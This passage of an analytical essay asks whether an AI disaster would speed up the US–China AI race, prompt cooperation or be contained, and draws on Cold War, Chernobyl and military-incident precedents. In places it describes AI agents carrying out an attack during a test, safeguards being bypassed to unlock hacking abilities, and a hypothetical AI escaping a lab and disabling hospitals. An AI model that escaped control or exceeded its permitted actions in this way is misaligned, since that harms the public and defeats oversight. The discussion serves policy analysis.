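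Sputnik was only partly responsible for this. Eisenhower's government had announced a satellite programme in 1955 and was already building long-range missiles. Most of NASA's enormous budget was for the Moon landing, which Kennedy proposed in 1961, weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed. Sputnik accelerated a race that had already begun, and an AI disaster would probably do the same to the AI race if it had any effect.

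More importantly, Sputnik was a rival's success and killed nobody, so it resembles the surprise release of a powerful Chinese model much more than an American model shutting down American hospitals. The Apollo 1 fire is a closer comparison for a failure during a race. It killed three astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal on 27 January 1967. NASA flew no crews for about 20 months while engineers worked out the likely causes and rebuilt the spacecraft, but it still landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that NASA could make those repairs because its engineers understood every component of the rocket, whereas AI developers can't trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause in the same way. A country that pressed on as NASA did, but without that understanding, would resume the race with the fault still there.

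### American and Chinese policy in 2026

The incidents of 2026, especially the July attack on Hugging Face, are a first test of whether an AI disaster would speed up the race, though a mild one. American leaders talked constantly about the race afterwards, but they had also done so before.

At the start of July, before the attack, President Trump told an interviewer that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). He accepted the need for some guard rails but wanted "to do as little as possible". On 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "negative forces" were exaggerating the risks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. On 22 September he told the United Nations that whoever wins "SI" (super intelligence, his administration's new name for AI in general)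 wins. He also rejected a "globalist scheme" to control the technology in that speech, according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. A few days later he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. His position had barely changed since July, so the incidents had neither created nor softened it.

Bessent's language changed more. In June he ranked falling behind China as the greatest risk from AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. A Chinese account of the same speech, ifeng's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), adds that he thought China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. By that reasoning, even safety talks are an argument for racing. On 8 September he went further, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." This closely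 fits the standard description of a securitizing move, including the point of no return. The Straits Times, in *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, judges that he was mainly addressing Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. In similar remarks reported in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, he ruled out a pause because, he said, "China won't pause".

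In November, Bessent told CNBC that every AI-based attack now seen comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is to keep American laboratories at the frontier, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. His claim about the attacks is false if it covers the July attack, which American AI agents carried out during an American company's test. He may have meant only deliberate attacks, but the 2025 hacking campaign was deliberate and used Claude. Bessent used the danger of AI to argue for stronger American AI, and left American systems out of the list of dangers. This is the clearest sign in 2026 of the shift that the theory predicts.

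The incidents have had much less visible influence on military policy. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will build and supply drones and other robotic systems across the armed forces. He cited cheap computing and "superintelligence" among the causes of a faster pace of war. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* attributes the decision to the Pentagon's shift towards cheaper weapons and to the war in Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. Hegseth had also promised such a command long before the Hugging Face attack, in testimony on 29 April (DefenseScoop, 2026) that MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command* describes. The command's creation is therefore evidence of an arms race, but it doesn't show that an AI accident started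 one.

The order restricting Anthropic's models also came before July, but it better shows how a safety scare can become a matter of national rivalry. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that an American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5.

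Anyone, including an American criminal, could have exploited weak safeguards, but the order restricted access by nationality. One of its legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. This fits the securitization account well, but it fits the idea of a race to deploy AI less well, because the immediate effect was to take two of the most advanced American models off the market. A state can slow its own companies when it tightens control over AI for the sake of the race. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

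China's public statements are harder to interpret. On 9 September Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, rejected an American accusation that Chinese companies had copied American models. Soha's *Mỹ ‘sẽ không còn tương lai’ nếu thua Trung Quốc* quotes her attributing China's progress to its own technological strength and calling for more cooperation to advance AI. She did not offer a slowdown, but she was responding to a claim about copying, so her answer doesn't show that China had considered a slowdown and rejected it. NDTV Profit reported that Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said China would never let any country dominate AI and was "so committed to push forward AI leadership" for that reason. Gao does not speak for the government. Still, the arguments from the two countries are similar, since each presents its own country's progress as protection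 against the other's dominance.

### The pressure to slow down

The incidents seem to have had more effect on the companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it and promised similar safety practices. Yeni Şafak reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported more controlled development, and it connects their concern to reports of AI-assisted hacking, foreign propaganda and dangerous biological research. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", added to the pressure. The summer's incidents of escaped and misused systems probably contributed to these calls. But the companies' leaders also compete with one another, and a limit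 on everybody would spare each of them the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

Trump dismissed the idea the next day. But on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures might make development safer but would not in themselves slow it, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. MK.ru's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), published the same day, reports that Trump said at a White House event that the race with China can have only a winner and a loser, so he evidently saw no conflict between the accord and the race.

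The American public may be harder to persuade. Trump warned in late August that opposition to data centres could hand China the advantage, according to the Straits Times article on Bessent's September remarks. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and jobs as well as safety, so the incidents can explain only part of their resistance. Calling the race a matter of survival did not end that resistance. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview on 22 November, after the congressional elections, Bessent blamed a fall in share prices partly on the Democrats' wish to slow construction. VOA reports that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called that month for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Meanwhile, Trump used the rivalry to justify another measure, without referring to accidents. He announced that American companies could not build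 data centres abroad "because China will take all of them".

Race policy therefore predated the incidents of 2026, which did not visibly speed it up. The incidents gave some company leaders a reason to ask for restraint and at least one official a new argument for going faster. A disaster that killed thousands could have a much larger effect in either direction, because it would get the attention of people who ignored a break-in at a software platform.

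### How to measure an acceleration

Plans made before an incident can easily distort a comparison of policy before and after it, which is the obvious test of the incident's effect. *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (The National, 2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in the 2027 fiscal year, about 240 times the previous year's $226 million. If Congress approves the request, anyone comparing spending before and after July 2026 might conclude that the Hugging Face attack prompted the increase, even though Hegseth was already defending the request in April.

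The budget request for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027, will be a better guide because officials will have finished it knowing about the incidents. Pentagon requests normally include projections for later years, so researchers can compare the 2028 request with the department's earlier projection for that year. If the request is higher and officials cite AI incidents among their reasons, that would support the acceleration view. China publishes too little about its military spending for this comparison, so researchers would have to rely on rougher signs such as chip purchases and data-centre construction.

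Export rules can show why a government acted as well as when. A government frightened by the technology itself would restrict models above some level of capability for all users, while one frightened mainly by a rival would restrict foreigners and let its own companies continue. The June order was written to restrict only foreigners, but in practice it restricted all users for a while.

A restricted model launch in August would not show that the Hugging Face attack had made companies more cautious, because a second American developer had already limited a new model to a small group of partners on 26 June, weeks before the attack, at the government's request. Stronger evidence of caution would be a company delaying a finished model after an incident and continuing to hold it back after a competitor released one. If the company ended the delay within days of a Chinese launch, that would show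 that competitive pressure had outweighed its caution.

The most useful comparison would be between two incidents of similar severity, one involving an American system and the other a Chinese one. If blame drives the race, Washington would spend more and restrict more after the Chinese incident than after the American one. The Hugging Face attack provides only the American case.

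## The case that a shared disaster would bring rivals to cooperate

A disaster could also frighten rival governments into holding back. Suppose an AI system escapes from an American laboratory, copies itself onto servers around the world, and disables hospitals in Chicago and Chengdu in the same week. Neither country can remove the system from its networks until engineers from both share what they know. Afterwards, Chinese officials remember that their own laboratories use similar methods, and American officials realise that a Chinese accident could reach them just as easily.

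Deaths from a disaster would make real a danger that leaders had known only as a hypothetical in briefings. Leaders would also see that their rival faces the same danger, since having the more powerful system had protected nobody. The disaster would also give them political cover to change course. A president who had equated a slowdown with surrender could say that the facts had changed, and opponents would struggle to call him weak for trying to prevent a second disaster.

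*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight and more often follow a major failure. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, for example, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks. Chatham House expects an AI crisis to have a similar effect by forcing leaders to decide quickly and weakening those who could normally block an agreement.

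Simple algebra shows how frightened two rival governments must be to cooperate. Suppose each can race or hold back. A government that races alone gains an advantage worth $g$, one that is left behind loses $l$, and each government that races exposes both countries to a danger $d$. If its rival holds back, a government gains $g - d$ by racing and nothing by holding back, so it should hold back when $d > g$. If its rival races, it loses $l + d$ by holding back and $2d$ by racing, so it should hold back only when $d > l$.

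Leaders who think $d$ is small will race. If a disaster convinces them that $d$ is greater than $g$ but still less than $l$, each government will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. In this situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, fear makes cooperation possible, but the governments still need a way to check on each other. A disaster may also raise $g$ and $l$ by showing what the technology can do. The case for cooperation therefore depends on the disaster increasing leaders' fear of AI more than their attraction to it.

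### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the missiles leave. While he and Khrushchev exchanged letters, American forces prepared to invade. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022), Kennedy told his brother during the crisis that the risk of nuclear war was between one in three and even. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

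On 27 October, the worst day of the crisis, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. At sea, American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Soviet submarines near the blockade line carried nuclear torpedoes, and the National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington, describes extreme heat and failing equipment aboard them. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on B-59, spoke about that night at a conference in 1997, and the Archive thinks his account implies that the captain could have used a nuclear torpedo against the American ships.

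Kennedy's advisers did not know about those torpedoes, or that the Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, records that one ship delivered 90 nuclear warheads on 4 October and that another 68 arrived on 23 October, while Defense Secretary Robert McNamara believed that none had reached the island. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, says the troops had authority to fire these weapons at an invading force. Norris says Khrushchev withdrew that authority after Kennedy's speech on 22 October, but notes disagreement about whether he had ever granted it.

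Americans learned of the submarine's torpedo and the short-range weapons only decades later, so neither can explain why Kennedy wanted agreements in 1963. Likewise, an AI near miss that a company kept secret would not make any government more cautious.

### Agreements and a missile build-up

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance of the settlement on the radio. On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In *Threats of War, Chances for Peace*, Sachs credits Kennedy's vision and skill with turning the crisis into the beginning of arms control.

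In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled atomic energy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* blames Cold War mistrust for the plan's rejection and notes that effective treaties came only after a near miss and two decades of escalation. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the danger just a year before the plan, but the two sides did not share that danger equally because only the United States had the bomb. The EastWest Institute's *Controlling Cyber Conflict* says the plan would have locked the Soviet Union into technological inferiority. By 1962, however, each side could kill millions of the other's people. This suggests that an AI disaster would do little for cooperation if one country had a large lead and the other still hoped to catch up.

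Nye has called what happened over these decades "nuclear learning". Nye (1987), *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, separates simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it sees that its goals conflict and changes its priorities. The hotline needed only simple learning, since both governments could keep their aims and pursue them more safely. An example of complex learning would be a government concluding that it could not make itself safe by making its rival feel unsafe. Nye found different degrees of learning in the five areas he examined, which included the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them and the stability of the arms race. He also thinks the process is slow. Nye (2011), *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security*, says that governments learn from knowledge, study and experience.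 Setting up an incident line for AI would be simple learning, while deciding to stop racing would be complex learning.

*Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate thesis, tries to test whether Khrushchev himself learned from the crisis. It weighs learning against other explanations, such as the nuclear balance and the Soviet quarrel with China, and concludes that the crisis led him to reconsider his beliefs.

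He may also have concluded that he needed more missiles. In November 1962, while negotiating the removal of Soviet bombers from Cuba, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told the American John McCloy, "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again!" Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later* treats the remark as a summary of what Moscow had learned. In the following years, the Soviet Union expanded its forces of every kind. The 1962 figures below come from Norris, and the Soviet figures for 1970 are approximate.

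| | United States, 1962 | Soviet Union, 1962 | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles based on land | 182 | about 42 | 1,054 | about 1,300 |
| Long-range missiles on submarines | 112 | 0 | 656 | about 300 |

In 1965 McNamara told an interviewer, wrongly, that the Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to build a force as large as America's.

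Historians still dispute how far the crisis caused either the agreements or the build-up. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he learned from the crisis how important long-range missiles were. But he had almost certainly sent missiles to Cuba because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet soil. Moscow approved one of its main new missiles, the SS-9, in the spring of 1962, and ordered the more numerous SS-11 in 1963. The crisis therefore probably reinforced a build-up that was already under way.

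Work on the test ban had also begun earlier, in 1958, but negotiators got stuck on inspections. They solved the problem in 1963 by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg to explain the treaty differently. Moscow feared a West Germany with nuclear weapons, and a ban on atmospheric tests would make it much harder for any new state to develop them. On this account, the crisis mattered because Khrushchev's failure persuaded him that he could gain no more from confrontation. This precedent is less hopeful than one based on shared fear, since an AI disaster might not leave either government feeling defeated. But it suggests another basis for a deal, because the superpowers cooperated partly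 to keep a dangerous technology from others. Washington and Beijing might do the same to keep powerful AI from terrorists or smaller states.

Cameron also shows that the Kennedy administration promoted the treaty at home as a way to stay ahead. McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could increase America's nuclear superiority because American scientists were better at underground testing. Most plausibly, the crisis encouraged both the agreements and the build-up. Leaders became more careful to avoid an unintended war but remained just as determined to win the competition. After an AI disaster, governments could similarly improve how they warn each other and still spend more on the AI race.

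### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing in public. On 28 April, workers at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden, detected abnormally high radiation and found that their own reactors were not the source. Swedish officials pressed Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a short statement admitting an accident. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in the first wave, and fallout contaminated farmland across much of Europe. Soviet scientists gave a detailed account only in late August, at a Vienna meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards.

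On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. One sets out how states can ask for and offer help after a nuclear accident. The other, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, deals with the Soviet silence. It applies when an accident at a state's reactor or other nuclear facility releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and endanger people in another country. The state must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then keep supplying information that would help them limit the harm.

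The convention leaves out a great deal:

- A state need not report an accident whose effects stay within its borders, and it makes its own judgement about whether a release could endanger its neighbours.
- Accidents with nuclear weapons fall outside the duty to notify, although states may report them voluntarily.
- No inspectors check whether states comply, and the convention sets no penalty for silence.
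- It does nothing to make reactors safer. States did not adopt a convention on that subject until 1994.

These gaps help explain the speed, since governments promised to warn each other but gave up nothing they were competing for. It also helped that the IAEA already had the Soviet Union as a member, lawyers and engineers on its staff, and voluntary guidelines on notification from the year before. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, had a reason to agree because the concealment had embarrassed a government that was starting to promise openness. Chernobyl is good evidence that rivals can quickly agree to share warnings after a disaster, but much weaker evidence about whether they would slow a race. If an AI disaster led only to a similar convention, the convention might reduce existential risk slightly, but a faster race could easily outweigh that benefit.

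### Three Mile Island and the ozone layer

Seven years before Chernobyl, the cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. About 140,000 people left their homes, although very little radiation escaped. Several foreign governments sent observers or reviewed their own plants, but nobody negotiated a treaty, because the harm had stayed in the United States and American regulators could fix the faults themselves.

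The accident did have a delayed effect abroad. American power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspected one another's plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, operators from many countries, including the Soviet Union, modeled a world association on it. A modest AI accident could be similarly useful if companies responded by building an inspection system that governments could later adopt.

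Much of the work to protect the ozone layer came before the shock of the Antarctic ozone hole. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Industry fought regulation for years. But the United Nations Environment Programme kept governments talking, and they signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica.

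In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later strengthened it into a near-total phase-out. By then DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The Reagan administration, which usually disliked regulation, also backed a strong treaty. The ozone hole made the problem urgent, but governments could act quickly because they had a forum for negotiating and the companies that stood to lose had found a way to profit.

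### Five conditions, and how AI compares

These cases suggest five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution can host talks and draft an agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can clearly attribute the harm | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| The harm crosses borders | No | Yes | Yes |
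| Governments' political interests align | Little reason to act together | Yes | Yes |
| A solution is ready | Yes, at home | Yes, for notification | Yes |
| Result | No treaty | Two conventions in five months | Treaty in just over two years |

The ozone case shows that governments can reach an agreement without every condition in place. They signed the Montreal Protocol shortly before scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

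An AI disaster would probably meet the condition about borders, since software and pathogens spread easily, though a power failure confined to the United States would not.

International institutions for governing AI exist but are weak. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with a first report from an independent scientific panel, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the panel has the IAEA's decades of technical work or its experience of drafting agreements between hostile states. This matters because Chatham House finds that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions and monitoring systems. The United States and China agreed in September on a line for reporting AI incidents, which would help, though it covers only those two countries.

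An AI disaster would be harder to trace to its source than Chernobyl, where the fallout led back to one reactor. The AI system might run on rented servers in several countries, and the best records could belong to the company with the most to lose from releasing them.

The major powers' political interests align only on a narrow set of dangers. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes these powers as beginning to agree about the most catastrophic ones. But a government can fear a catastrophe and still think that winning the race is the best protection from it, as American officials argued throughout the autumn.

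Whether a solution is ready depends on what governments want to achieve. They could adapt the 1986 notification rules to AI within months. But misalignment has no ready fix comparable to the substitutes for CFCs, because developers do not know how to remove it reliably, and rivals have never tested a system for verifying limits on AI development. A disaster that crossed borders would therefore meet two of the five conditions for an agreement on warnings and partly meet the others. It would clearly meet only one of the conditions for an agreement to slow development.

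This count is rough, because the conditions come from a handful of famous cases, many of them famous because a treaty followed. "Political alignment" is also partly circular, since the best evidence that governments' interests aligned is often that they signed an agreement. Fukushima fits the pattern less well. The 2011 accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, the IAEA was available and nobody doubted the source, yet states agreed only on a non-binding action plan. They may have felt less need for a treaty because the 1986 conventions already existed and much of the fallout drifted over the Pacific. Studies of earthquakes, tsunamis and epidemics cover many more disasters, but those rarely involve a technology that rivals are competing to build. Among the cases here, only the Cuban missile crisis did, and it was followed by both a treaty and a missile buildup.

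## The case that governments would contain the incident

Most dangerous incidents between states lead to neither a war nor a treaty. For example, a crew fires on the wrong ship, the governments exchange protests, and months or years later one of them pays compensation. People who expect an AI disaster to end the same way assume that leaders who did not want a war before the disaster will rarely want one afterwards, and that such leaders are good at finding reasons not to fight. They don't have to assume that leaders are wise or peaceful.

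### Why accidents rarely start wars

During the Cold War, many strategists feared that a false alarm, a faulty part or a rogue officer would set off a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a mishap leads to war only if someone decides to respond to it. The danger is greatest when leaders think they will lose by waiting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey went further in *The Causes of War* (1973), arguing that no war is accidental, though wars are usually longer and bloodier than leaders intended. Evan Luard, who surveyed wars since 1400 in *War in International Society* (1986), could not find one that had started by accident.

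Whether wars start by accident is partly a matter of definition. If any decision to fight makes a war deliberate, then the war of 1898 was deliberate, even though many Americans supported it because of a probably false belief about the *Maine*. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that accidents seldom cause war between states that had no other reason to fight.

Bargaining theory helps explain why. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each of them 20. Each can expect to gain 30 by fighting, so both would do better with any settlement that gives each more than 30. An accident that kills some sailors barely changes these numbers, and compensation is far cheaper than war. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes two reasons why states may still fail to settle. They may be unsure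 how strong the other side is, or unable to trust it to keep an agreement. An ordinary accident creates neither problem, but a disaster that revealed a large lead in AI could create both, because the weaker state would not know what its rival could do next or whether to believe a promise of restraint.

James Fearon, the political scientist who did most to develop this theory, thinks nuclear weapons would restrain leaders even then. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. To disarm it, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand. Aggressors often start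 wars when they expect a quick and fairly easy victory, according to Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, and an AI disaster would not give them one.

Fearon thinks war is still possible between nuclear powers. He compares a crisis between them to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. An AI accident in a quiet year would give the two sides little to compete over, but during a confrontation over Taiwan they would already be accepting such risks.

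### Six routes from AI to war

Writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, four researchers at RAND apply this kind of reasoning to AI. RAND summarises the routes that they examine in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, 2025):

- AI gives a state a military or economic advantage, and its leaders see a chance for aggression.
- A state fears that a rival will gain such an advantage and attacks first.
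- AI lowers the human and material costs of war, so leaders are readier to start one.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders turn public anger against a foreign enemy.
- An AI system takes military action that nobody intended, by accident or because people have lost control of it.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

An autonomous accident would follow the fifth route, although a disaster could also encourage a preventive attack or a search for foreign scapegoats. The researchers think all six routes are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. They argue that leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises reduce the risk further.

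Given these restraints, an accident would cause a war only under a demanding set of conditions. The system would have to do serious harm before its operators could stop it. The injured government would have to treat the harm as an attack, or as an excuse to attack. Its leaders would then have to prefer retaliation to accepting an explanation and compensation, despite the risk of nuclear war. The other side would have to hit back, and every later attempt to stop the exchange would have to fail.

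Human oversight looks strongest in the highest-stakes decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for using AI in nuclear decisions. The study would not have captured secret projects, but Chinese leaders have an obvious interest in keeping control of their weapons.

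In the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, Alex de Waal quotes the RAND researchers' view that decisions to start wars are "fundamentally about politics, not technology". He concedes that this may be true but objects that any risk above zero is alarming. His objection is a good reason to take precautions, but it is not evidence that war is more likely. A more serious limitation of the researchers' view is that it concerns a major war that AI triggers directly. They could be right about that even if an AI disaster led to a smaller war or a faster arms race.

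### Five incidents that did not lead to war

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had seen the plane coming but did not expect an attack, because the United States was leaning towards Iraq. Saddam Hussein expressed regret within a day, and Iraq said the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one. Washington accepted that it was a mistake, although Iraq never let American investigators question the pilot. President Reagan called Iran the villain, and Iraq later agreed to pay about $27 million to the sailors' families.

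The United States treated Iran very differently. When an Iranian mine damaged another American frigate in April 1988, killing no one, the US Navy destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and sank or crippled several vessels. Iran had laid the mine deliberately, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, Washington very likely would not have settled for a letter of regret if the jet that hit the *Stark* had been Iranian.

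On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter descending to attack. The Pentagon admitted within hours that the plane was civilian, but took until 19 August to publish an investigation showing that it had been climbing normally. The ship's advanced computer system had tracked it correctly, and the crew had misread the data. Iran's leaders called the shooting deliberate. After nearly eight years of war with Iraq, they were in no condition to fight the United States as well, and two weeks after the shooting they accepted a ceasefire. Many historians think the shooting contributed to that decision because Iran's leaders mistook an accident for a sign that Washington was about to join the war.

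The two incidents between the United States and China are the most relevant, because neither government ever accepted the other's account.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said within a day that it had struck the wrong building, and President Clinton apologised publicly. China's government thought the attack was deliberate. Crowds besieged the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts. Nearly six weeks after the bombing, an American envoy brought a full explanation, which China rejected. But China's leaders wanted trade and membership of the World Trade Organization, so they allowed the protests for a few days and then restrained them. The United States paid compensation, and by November the two governments had agreed terms for China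 to join.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held them for 11 days. Each government immediately blamed the other's pilot, and they have never agreed on what happened. The crew went home after the American ambassador signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. The wording allowed China to call the letter an apology while the United States denied accepting blame.

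Governments established the facts fastest in Poland. On 15 November 2022, while Russia was bombarding Ukraine, a missile killed two men in the Polish village of Przewodów. An early news report, citing an American intelligence official, blamed Russian missiles, as did Ukraine's president. A Russian attack could have obliged the rest of NATO to help defend Poland. Poland and its allies waited for the tracking data, and by the next day they had concluded that the missile was probably a stray from Ukraine's air defences.

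Poland was the only case in which solid evidence was the main reason the incident was contained. In the other cases, the injured government was friendly towards the attacker, too weak to fight, or more interested in something else. This strengthens the case for containment after an AI disaster, when evidence may be slow or disputed, because governments that want to avoid a war can do so without agreeing on what happened.

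### Why the record may mislead

The same cases are also weak evidence, because people remember them as incidents that governments contained. If an accident leads to war, historians usually explain the war by its deeper causes and stop calling the incident an accident. Leaving out the *Maine* because the United States already had a quarrel with Spain removes the kind of case that would count against containment.

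Five cases would prove little even if chosen at random. If 45% of such incidents led to war, five in a row would still end peacefully about one time in twenty. An AI disaster might also differ from these cases. None of them killed more than 290 people, and China in 1999 and 2001 was far weaker than the United States and had much more to lose from a fight than it might have now.

Some of the restraint may have been luck. In 1983, NATO forces practised with dummy nuclear warheads. Soviet commanders could not tell that they were dummies and readied real ones. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts how an American general, Leonard Perroots, worked out what was happening and advised his superiors not to respond in kind. A different officer might have advised otherwise. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), American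 radar operators reported a missile heading for Florida because a training tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Nothing exploded, and the alert ended. These episodes could mean that the safeguards worked, or that a few more like them would have ended in war.

Selection bias can also make escalation look more likely than it is. People who fear escalation tend to study the famous near misses rather than the thousands of airspace violations and collisions that diplomats settle quickly. A fair estimate of the risk would need a list of all serious incidents, including those followed by war, with some measure of how hostile the two states already were.

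### A larger and faster disaster with nobody to apologise

Those who expect escalation reply that an AI disaster could differ from all these incidents in its size, its speed, and who or what caused it. A president can ask the public for patience after the deaths of 37 sailors, but perhaps not after the deaths of 30,000 civilians. No accident between great powers has been large enough to test this.

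In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, fears a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do great damage before people understand what is happening. Hotlines may be too slow to stop it unless governments prepare in advance, and AI systems may not be deterred as people are. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) suggests that past cases in which autonomous systems fired on friendly forces or civilians could show how such failures begin. According to DefenceTalk's *Future of War*, the same study concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

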